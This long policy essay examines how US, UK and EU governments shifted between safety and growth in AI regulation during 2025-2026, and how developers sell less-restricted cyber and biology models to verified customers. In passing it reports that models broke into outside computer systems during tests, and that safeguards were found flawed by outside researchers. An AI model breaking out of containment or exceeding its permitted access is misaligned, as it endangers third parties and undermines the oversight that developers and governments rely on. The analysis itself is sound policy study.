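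Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, with technology executives in the Oval Office. He called off the ceremony after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers wanted" (Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. Twelve days later, he signed a very similar order without a ceremony.

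The lobbying did get something. In the May draft, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The final version cut this to 30. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which opens by praising American refusal to "stifle this innovation", the process works roughly like this:

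- Within 60 days, officials design a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and choose a threshold.
- Developers may work with the government to find out whether a model they are building crosses it.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and codebreaking service, decides which models do. These are "covered frontier models".
- Developers may then give the government early access, and help it choose trusted partners who also get the model early to fix their own systems.

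Every step in the order that involves a developer is voluntary, and Trump expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order, but Senator Bernie Sanders thought it did almost nothing.

Lawyers disagreed a little about how new this was. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with testing the most advanced models before release. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that CAISI already had voluntary agreements for such testing, through a process that began under Biden. The second view seems more accurate about the testing itself, but the president had now put his name to it and the NSA was in charge. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

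The announcement still used the language of 2025, and the White House apparently still thought it important to say that a test for hacking ability was not censorship. It insisted that it was not overseeing all new models, which it said would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

### A voluntary review and a compulsory block

In the same month, the Commerce Department imposed a much harsher, mandatory measure. It blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in practice ended all sales of both. Trump had just promised that there would be no licensing of AI models, but for more than two weeks Anthropic needed the government's permission to sell its best products, which officials could require under existing export law.

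Developers can learn more about what the government wants from its penalties than from any speech. A developer that breaks the "woke AI" rules loses a federal contract after a chance to fix the problem. When one of Anthropic's misuse safeguards failed, the company lost every customer for its newest models at once, and it got them back only after tightening the safeguard. With this audience, L (a developer's loss from being seen to loosen) is plainly positive and large for misuse safeguards.

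Developers may also have learned a less useful lesson from the block, which is to let fewer outsiders test their safeguards. Anthropic hadn't loosened anything. Outside researchers found a flaw in one of its safeguards, and the government found out. Meanwhile, a company selling an open-source model with its safeguards removed has none that could fail, and the voluntary checks exempt such models from review.

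### An accord with deadlines

Over the summer, models from OpenAI and other developers broke into outside computer systems. On September 29, the heads of the leading companies signed a safety accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety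 pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it "a start". Sacks, who had fought the May draft, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, and seemed to consider the matter settled. Basu notes that the text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which allows either reading.

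An accord with no penalties depends heavily on reputation, and it needs dates and definitions before anyone can say that a company has broken it. The accord gained some of these on December 3, when the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

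The order of those dates is odd, since the companies must hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check. The companies will also choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform there. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because AI companies now face a government that has shown it will shut off a model. But the government would first have to learn of a problem, which the auditors are supposed to find.

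Biden's voluntary commitments were also a White House pact, and within two years a congressional investigation had used the list of signatories to decide which companies to contact. Signing a safety commitment therefore carries a risk, because it stays on the record after the administration that asked for it has left office. The six companies signed Trump's pact anyway, probably because refusing looked riskier.

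### The midterms

The congressional elections in November 2026 tested whether opposing either side of the debate over AI regulation would hurt politicians at the polls. Leading the Future, a campaign group supporting candidates who favored light regulation, had started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports safety rules.

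*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well. Transformer also judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, for reasons that mostly had little to do with AI, and a group can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. The results are therefore poor evidence that voters punish looseness on AI safety, but better evidence for nervous candidates that industry money couldn't guarantee them protection.

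The change of control matters more directly, because Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027 and Jordan will lose the power to issue subpoenas about censorship. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects the new majority to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, with AI at the top of its agenda. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it.

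### How much the government reversed itself

The June order came less than sixteen months after Vance's speech, and the Accord less than twenty months after it. The change in position does not look complete when the four kinds of restriction are considered separately.

| Restriction | The government in 2025 | The government in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content rules | Hostile to those it considered political | Still hostile, with contract terms to match |
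| Misuse safeguards | Kept voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Blocked two models after a safeguard failed |
| Use limits on the government itself | Accepted them in contracts | Demanded "any lawful use" and punished a refusal |
| Safety commitments | Investigated companies that had signed Biden's | Got six companies to sign its own |

Only the last row shows a clear reversal towards strictness. The government moved from mild to strong support for misuse safeguards, came to favor looser limits on use, and kept the same position on content rules. A developer that had paid attention to the rules of 2025 and ignored the rhetoric would have predicted most of this.

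The rhetoric still mattered, because companies had to plan before the rules existed. Suppose the government rewards a loosening with 10 million dollars every half-year while it is in a permissive mood and takes away 10 million every half-year when it is in a strict one. Each half-year there is a chance s that the mood stays the same. Starting from a permissive mood, the average reward t half-years from now is 10 × (2s−1)^t. With d as the weight on the next period, all the future rewards add up to

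10 × d(2s−1)/(1 − d(2s−1)).

The next table uses d = 0.9. Its last column assumes that the developer can restore the restriction without penalty whenever the mood becomes strict, and loosen it again when the mood changes back.

| Average length of a mood | Value of loosening for good (millions) | Value of loosening that can be undone (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Forever | 90 | 90 |
| Four years | 21 | 55 |
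| Eighteen months | 4 | 47 |
| One year | 0 | 45 |

If the government's attitude lasts only eighteen months on average, a permanent loosening loses about 95% of its value, while one that the developer can undo keeps about half. Developers therefore still have reason to please an unreliable audience, but mainly through small gestures they can take back, such as issuing new guidelines, publishing a bias test or removing a web page. That is more or less what they offered in 2025, and it would have been foolish to dismantle their biology safeguards in response to a speech.

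The same reasoning applies to strictness. A developer that thinks the strict mood of late 2026 will pass has reason to appoint a safety team by the deadline but little reason to rebuild its training around safety. The new Congress makes that mood look more likely to last, at least until the next election.

### Looser for the government, stricter for everyone else

Trump signed the order on vetting dangerous models on June 2, 2026, and NSPM-11, which stops developers from blocking the government's own use of their models, on June 5. A shifting mood doesn't explain two policies signed three days apart. They are consistent, since a government may reasonably want powerful tools for its own soldiers and spies and also want to keep them from foreign hackers, much as it does with missiles.

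The developer's simplest response is to build two versions. Suppose the government would pay an extra 6 million a period for a model that rarely refuses government staff, but would impose a loss of 10 million if the public could get it too. Releasing one loose model to everybody would lose the developer 4 million. A separate loose version for the government would gain it 6 million minus the cost of maintaining that version, so the developer should build one if maintenance costs less than 6 million. The government's demand for a looser model then need not affect what the public gets, unless the developer can't afford two versions or somebody leaks the loose one.

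The greater danger is that the government could use a power created to tighten safety restrictions to demand that developers loosen them. The NSA decides which models count as dangerous, and it is part of the Department of War, which was trying to exclude Anthropic over its limits on how its models could be used. The tests are classified, so outsiders can't check whether a decision was fair. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with, and gave Anthropic as the example. According to Lennett, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another critic of regulation, warned that officials might extend their control to content.

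So far there is little sign of either. The Commerce Department lifted its block on Anthropic's models within weeks, once the company had fixed the flaw. At the time, the Department of War was still fighting Anthropic in court, and the company had not given up either of its use limits. If officials had wanted to lift the block in exchange for Anthropic dropping those limits, they could have tried then.

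## Other governments that moved from safety to growth

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Later hosts chose other names: the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

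A host gives up nothing by renaming an event, so a new name is weak evidence of what governments will do. But Britain and the EU also dropped or postponed laws, and those decisions matter more to developers.

### Rewarding a loosening or no longer punishing it

L is a developer's loss from being seen to loosen a restriction. Each government's contribution to L is what it gives the developer for keeping the restriction, minus what it would give if the developer loosened it. The figures below are invented and are in millions per period.

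| Government's policy | Developer keeps the restriction | Developer loosens it | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for loosening | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| No fines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subsidy for every developer | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Subsidy only for developers that loosen | 0 | 30 | −30 |

Only the last policy rewards developers for loosening safety restrictions. The US Department of War came close to it when it demanded "any lawful use" clauses. A government that tries equally hard to attract every developer adds nothing to L, even if its ministers often talk about growth.

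Removing a fine can still reverse a developer's incentive. Suppose the developer's other audiences would together reward loosening with 6 million per period. With the fine of 10 million in place, L is 10 − 6 = 4, so loosening costs the developer money. Without the fine, L is −6, so loosening makes the developer money. The government has then caused an inversion without paying anyone to loosen. But it can do this only if it had a penalty to remove, and much of what Britain and the EU gave up had never taken effect.

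### Britain's renamed institute

On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models for the British government. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. It would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team to study criminal misuse. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

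Critics didn't believe this. eWeek pointed out that the institute originally aimed to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Kyle (2025) explained this more fully in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Other programmes in Kyle's department would handle bias. The institute would take a leading role in testing both open and closed models, and it would keep studying whether models could cause harm by themselves, without a malicious user. The institute therefore lost bias, which is related to content rules, and kept the subjects related to misuse safeguards. Less than four months later, the US government divided the work of its own institute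 in a similar way, but Kyle did not complain in the letter that the earlier work was censorship.

The change gave developers almost no new reason to loosen safety restrictions. The institute is not a regulator and could not fine a company for a biased model. At most, a developer with a biased model could worry less about an embarrassing test result.

On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and scientific research. Amodei said Anthropic would keep working with the institute to evaluate its models. Anthropic is known for its caution, so the choice of partner suggests that Britain was not trying to reward loose restrictions.

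### Why Britain didn't sign in Paris

Britain and the United States had also refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration that week, although China signed it (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The two governments objected to different things, although Britain seemed to be following Washington. Vance attacked excessive regulation, while a British spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the British reasons in answer to a question from the House of Lords.

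There is reason to doubt that Britain refused to sign because the text was too weak on security, as this suggests. Downing Street also said that the declaration didn't reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), and Birtwistle told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Whatever Britain's reason, its refusal freed no developer from any duty, because the declaration was not binding.

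### The bill that didn't come

Britain's decision not to legislate mattered more in practice. The government had agreed with a parliamentary committee that AI needed its own law. It promised to consult soon on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, and to give the institute a basis in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

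The promise faded slowly. In July 2025, Twycross still wrote of a clear "ambition to bring forward AI legislation". Asked that month about giving the AI Security Institute legal powers, another minister said that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). By January 2026 the AI minister would not give a timetable for legislation (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). In May the King's Speech, which lists the laws the British government plans to pass, did not include an AI bill (Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

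Anonymous Labour Party sources said ministers were delaying the UK's AI safety bill to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* calls this kind of explanation convenient and looks for domestic causes instead, chiefly the government's hope that AI would produce economic growth. Both explanations could be true, but ministers' public statements fit the second better. Pinsent Masons reported that ministers said slow regulation was "undermining the UK's competitive edge" while the US, China, Singapore and Canada moved faster.

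In November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the result in *Guardrails for growth*. The institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anything will happen if it and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment.

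Without a law, Britain can do little to punish a developer for breaking a safety commitment. Developers may even have some leverage over the institute, which needs their permission to do its job and so has a reason not to annoy them. A legal right of access would remove that reason.

By then the government's attitude had changed again. Andy Burnham had become prime minister by July and broken up the technology department that Kyle once ran, which prompted urgent questions in the House of Lords (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). In September the government rejected a proposed ban on superintelligent AI but did not rule out narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In October the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

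On November 30, Burnham called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control, which he hopes the G20 will adopt as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency next year. He said that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and cited a recent cyberattack on the government's welfare department in which attackers probably used AI tools. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists another £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. Burnham asked companies to be open about risks and accept independent checks, but he did not announce a law requiring them to. Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) reports that the government was still refusing to commit to one the next day.

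### What the EU withdrew and postponed

The EU already had the AI Act of 2024 and had planned to add the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the AI had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*.

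The European Commission announced on February 11, 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025) reported that it later did so despite resistance from some member states and members of the European Parliament. The technology industry had been pressing for simpler rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal was already in trouble.

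Lawsuits give people leverage over companies they buy nothing from, as American gunmakers learned. The directive would have strengthened that leverage in Europe, so withdrawing it left L lower than developers might have expected. The withdrawal didn't remove any of victims' existing rights. Some victims will also benefit from the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and which member states must apply from December 9, 2026.

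The second retreat was the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. The EU rushed it through before August 2, 2026, when duties for many "high-risk" systems were due to begin, and it took effect on July 27. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the changes:

- Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, will begin on December 2, 2027.
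- Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will begin on August 2, 2028.
- Companies must support their employees' understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.
- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, gained wider powers.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the rules became more burdensome than expected because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would check compliance. The regulation says that it does not reduce the level of protection. That is hard to accept for the period of the delay, because a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2027 will have fewer protections than the original timetable promised.

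The delay has little to do with the restrictions that chatbot developers place on their models. High-risk duties depend on a system's purpose, and many fall on companies that build hiring or medical products. A developer that removed a misuse safeguard would gain nothing from the delay unless its model was part of such a product.

### What the EU kept and added

The same regulation makes one kind of loosening riskier for developers. Since December 2, it has prohibited AI systems for "nudification" (making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent) and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the rule by selling a system intended to produce such material, or if an ordinary system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it.

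The regulation counts refusal training, filters and usage restrictions as safeguards. These must match the state of the art, so the required standard should rise as the best developers improve. Competition made New York's garages more lenient, but under this rule one firm's improvement could force less careful rivals to catch up.

EU lawmakers left most content rules to developers. Their ban doesn't cover cartoonish images, nude images of people who don't exist, or explicit images of real people who have freely agreed. Under EU law, xAI could now let Grok's users create nude images of fictional people, but not undress real women in images without their consent.

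The regulation has a gap for open-weight models. It requires developers to anticipate ways around their safeguards that don't involve "significant technical modification". If someone else retrains a developer's image model to remove its refusals, the developer therefore seems to have a defence, although the person who distributes the altered version may not.

The Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales and restrict sales of a model. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their models' break-ins that summer. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the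 companies' replies.

The case may fail, because the AI Act exempts research and the attacks happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting the law's reach in October. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument succeeds, developers will have to consider European penalties when deciding how carefully to contain their models, long before selling them. If it fails, then in Europe too, safety commitments about internal testing will depend mostly on developers' concern for their reputations.

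### Competing for investment

Canada and Japan also chose not to regulate AI heavily. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and that May Japan passed an AI promotion law that imposes no fines on developers. As with the liability directive, developers in these countries avoided possible future penalties rather than existing ones.

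Governments often relax rules to attract investment, and each may feel it has no choice. Suppose two countries want the same AI laboratory, which would be worth 30 to whichever gets it. If their rules are equally strict, they have an equal chance. Otherwise, the laboratory will go to the country with looser rules. Relaxing the rules does harm worth 12 to a country's own people.

| | The other country stays strict | The other country relaxes |
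|---|---|---|
| Stay strict | 15 | 0 |
| Relax | 18 | 3 |

Each country does better by relaxing, whatever the other does, so both relax and each gets 3. If both had stayed strict, they would have got 15.

This trap exists only when a rule depends on where the developer works. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU, so a company that moves from Paris to London must still comply unless it gives up its EU customers. Weakening the Act would help an American developer's EU sales about as much as a French one's. Rules on research and testing do depend on location, so the pressure to compete is more plausible there.

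A government can offer a developer public contracts, money, electricity, land for data centres, or permission to try products that existing rules would block. Britain's main offer of such permission is the Regulating for Growth Bill, which it announced in May 2026. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the bill would create "sandboxes", in which companies could test AI with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions. Ministers said that similar schemes in Singapore and Canada had "boosted investor confidence", according to *New regulatory sandbox powers* (Privacy Laws & Business). Even if they did, that doesn't show that any AI developer invested because of the schemes or loosened its own restrictions in return.

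The strongest evidence that a government rewards developers for loosening safety restrictions would be a written condition, like those in Hegseth's memo to military purchasing officials. Britain's published agreement with Anthropic contains nothing similar. Other evidence would be a government giving strict developers worse terms than looser ones with equally good models, or reducing an offer after a developer adds a safeguard. Both are hard to check when negotiations are private. Britain's partnership with Anthropic is only weak evidence against a British preference for looser developers, because Anthropic's models were also among the best available.

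A sandbox could reward looser developers without any such condition, because permission to test with fewer safeguards is worth very little to a company that would keep them all anyway. The British government says that its bill "is not about deregulation" and that the sandboxes will have their own protections, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026). If those protections require a developer to keep its misuse safeguards on during a test, the sandbox will give it no reason to weaken them.

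## Selling looser models to verified customers

Tiered access lets a developer sell a model that refuses less to customers who pass a check, while the public gets one with full safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both cost $10 per million input tokens, according to Fortune (2026), so Anthropic wasn't charging extra for the looser model. It could still profit if security teams used the model more, or stayed as customers when they would otherwise have left.

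OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what verified customers get. A user asks for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published weakness in React, a common tool for building websites. The standard model refuses and offers to write a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit but refuses to try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber agrees to the trial and breaks into a test server. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be much more capable.

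### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Individuals with a paid plan, such as independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access. Organisations can apply for all three, though the upper two require a business-level account.

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants must describe their security work, and Anthropic asks for more evidence at the higher tiers. A firm that tests clients' defences by attacking them needs a credential such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a security flaw. A small firm with neither can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, publicly advertises its testing services,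 employs two certified testers and can produce a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the top tier.

Defense Access lifts blocks on work such as analysing malware and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds writing exploits and attacking systems with the owner's permission. Specialized Access covers the most dangerous techniques, as well as tests of critical systems such as power grids. No tier permits extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data, and every tier keeps the biology safeguards on.

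Anthropic normally stores what verified customers do with the model so it can look for misuse. Organisations that are already exempt from data storage can stay exempt for internal work, which leaves Anthropic with less to examine. The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, works in much the same way. Its guide, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, tells companies to fill in a form, pass a business check run by an outside firm, Persona, and wait for a decision. After approval, an administrator must still switch on the looser behaviour for particular staff or projects. The guide suggests requesting the React exploit as a test, since a refusal may mean something is wrong with the setup.

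| Scheme | Who can apply | What approval loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work on all Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models since the autumn |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Exploit writing and authorised attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised high-risk attacks on critical systems |
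| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Defensive work on some models, but not the newest |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced work on the newest models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red members with separate approval | OpenAI's most specialised security model |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Approved biology research on OpenAI's main models |

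A tier's name is a poor guide to how loose its model is. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports tests in which the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, the Blue version answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%. Blue is meant for more routine tasks, so these figures understate its value, but a customer who needed exploits gained almost nothing from it.

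OpenAI and Anthropic have also moved in opposite directions. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's wide access for verified users with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Now an independent researcher who passes an ID check can use the newest Mythos model with reduced safeguards. The same researcher can't normally get them on GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI reserves them for Daybreak Red, which doesn't accept individual applicants.

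### Biology

OpenAI's rules for biology are stricter about who can join. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an applicant must prove its identity and have a research purpose that fits its institution's mission. It also needs channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders who might misuse the model, and a named person who oversees access. A customer that suspects misuse must tell OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end the customer's access without a refund.

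The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over use that broke the terms. This gives an honest university a strong reason to watch its staff but does little to deter an impostor with no assets.

Eligible institutions can apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model. OpenAI also pays for selected developers and government partners to use it for work such as early warning of outbreaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals looser biology safeguards on several models, including Mythos.

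### When the government chooses the customers

For a short time in June 2026, the US government decided who could use some AI models. The Commerce Department had blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on June 26 the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved customers for a while, at the administration's request, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

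The limit on GPT-5.6 Sol has since ended, and customers can use it with standard safeguards without special approval. The government still helps choose who gets Anthropic's top tier. It has intelligence that Anthropic doesn't, so it could catch an impostor whom a private company would miss. This arrangement also means a foreign bank or power company may depend on American officials for the best tools to test its defences.

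Both developers also accept applications from government security teams, but on the developers' terms, which include the power to withdraw access. NSPM-11 directs American national security agencies not to accept that power in their contracts, so a developer that sells them a looser version may be unable to withdraw it, losing the last protection in a tiered scheme.

Anthropic also said in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it is more cautious with organisations that mainly work for the military, intelligence services or police, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose what they get.

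### Age checks

OpenAI's proposed adult mode would also have been a tier, with age as the only qualification. Age seems easier to check than a person's purpose, but the developer has to sort all its users by age, not just the few who apply.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 ChatGPT users are minors, and OpenAI's age estimate is wrong for one in ten people of any age. Ten minors get the adult version, and 90 adults lose it unless they can prove their age. Adjusting the estimate to catch more minors would also mistake more adults for minors.

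Anthropic avoided having two versions of Claude by closing it to minors in September 2026. xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying customers, but this is a weak check because a credit card doesn't prove that the user is an adult, let alone that the woman in a photograph has agreed to its use.

### When two tiers pay

In this invented example, a developer sells to security teams and to ordinary companies. All figures are in millions per period. The security teams spend 10 on a strict model and would spend 40 on a loose one. Ordinary companies spend 90, but they would cut that by 50 if the loose model were open to everyone, including attackers.

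With two tiers, the developer pays V to check applicants and wrongly admits a share a of the attackers. If damage rises in proportion to the number of attackers admitted, ordinary companies withdraw 50a. The developer's income after the cost of checks is

40 + (90 − 50a) − V = 130 − 50a − V.

| What the developer offers | Security teams spend | Ordinary companies spend | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
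| One strict model | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| One loose model | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Two tiers, 2% of attackers admitted | 40 | 89 | 5 | 124 |
| Two tiers, 60% of attackers admitted | 40 | 60 | 5 | 95 |
| Two tiers, 2% admitted, expensive checks | 40 | 89 | 35 | 94 |

Offering two tiers is better for the developer than offering one strict model if 50a + V is less than 30, where a is the share of attackers wrongly admitted to the looser tier and V is the cost of checks. If checks cost 5, two tiers are better as long as the developer wrongly admits less than half of the attackers.

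That is too optimistic, because the attackers who get through will tend to be the most capable. An intelligence service can register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. Anthropic similarly says that in biology, sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Suppose only 10% of attackers got in, but they accounted for 60% of the damage that all the attackers would have done. Ordinary companies would then withdraw 30, and the developer would again earn 95, less than with one strict model.

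The developer also has to decide how carefully to check customers. Suppose careful checks cost 10, admit 2% of attackers and turn away a third of the genuine security teams, whose extra spending is worth 10. Quick checks cost 2, turn nobody away and admit 20% of attackers. Attackers also harm people who buy nothing from the developer. If every attacker got in, these outsiders would lose 150.

| Choice | Developer's total | Loss to outsiders | Total after that loss |
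|---|---|---|---|
| One strict model | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Two tiers, careful checks | 109 | 3 | 106 |
| Two tiers, quick checks | 118 | 30 | 88 |

The developer earns the most with quick checks. Society as a whole would do best with careful checks, and would be better off with no loose tier than with one that uses quick checks. A developer's profit from a verification scheme is therefore no evidence that its checks are strict enough. Lawsuits or government penalties could correct this incentive if they made the developer pay for the harm to outsiders.

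### Researchers who can't get in

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, users complained that its safeguards were too sensitive. The phrase "permanent underclass" in Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* refers to the worry that people without the best AI will fall behind for good. Anthropic said at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any rerouting to a weaker model. But this average over all users is a poor measure of how the safeguards affected biologists, because Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked.

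In cybersecurity, the "permanent" restriction on access has so far lasted about six months, the time between the release of Mythos Preview to 40 organisations and the opening of Defense Access to individuals. But a stronger model can restart the wait. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November for a small number of approved customers.

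O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that this kind of access protects companies that can afford to meet the requirements, but not the open-source projects they depend on, which lack the budget. The volunteers who maintain those projects will be less prepared when attackers get similar models. The objection applies less to Anthropic, which lets maintainers apply as individuals. In August it also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

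Biologists have a stronger complaint about OpenAI. In a thread on the company's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan describes paying for ChatGPT personally because the university has no budget for it. Only institutions can apply for trusted access, so the virologist is moving to other AI services. A researcher in Brazil adds that scientists there already have less equipment and software than those in richer countries. A handful of angry posts can't show how common this is, but there is a real flaw in checking whoever holds the account when some scientists use personal accounts for their work.

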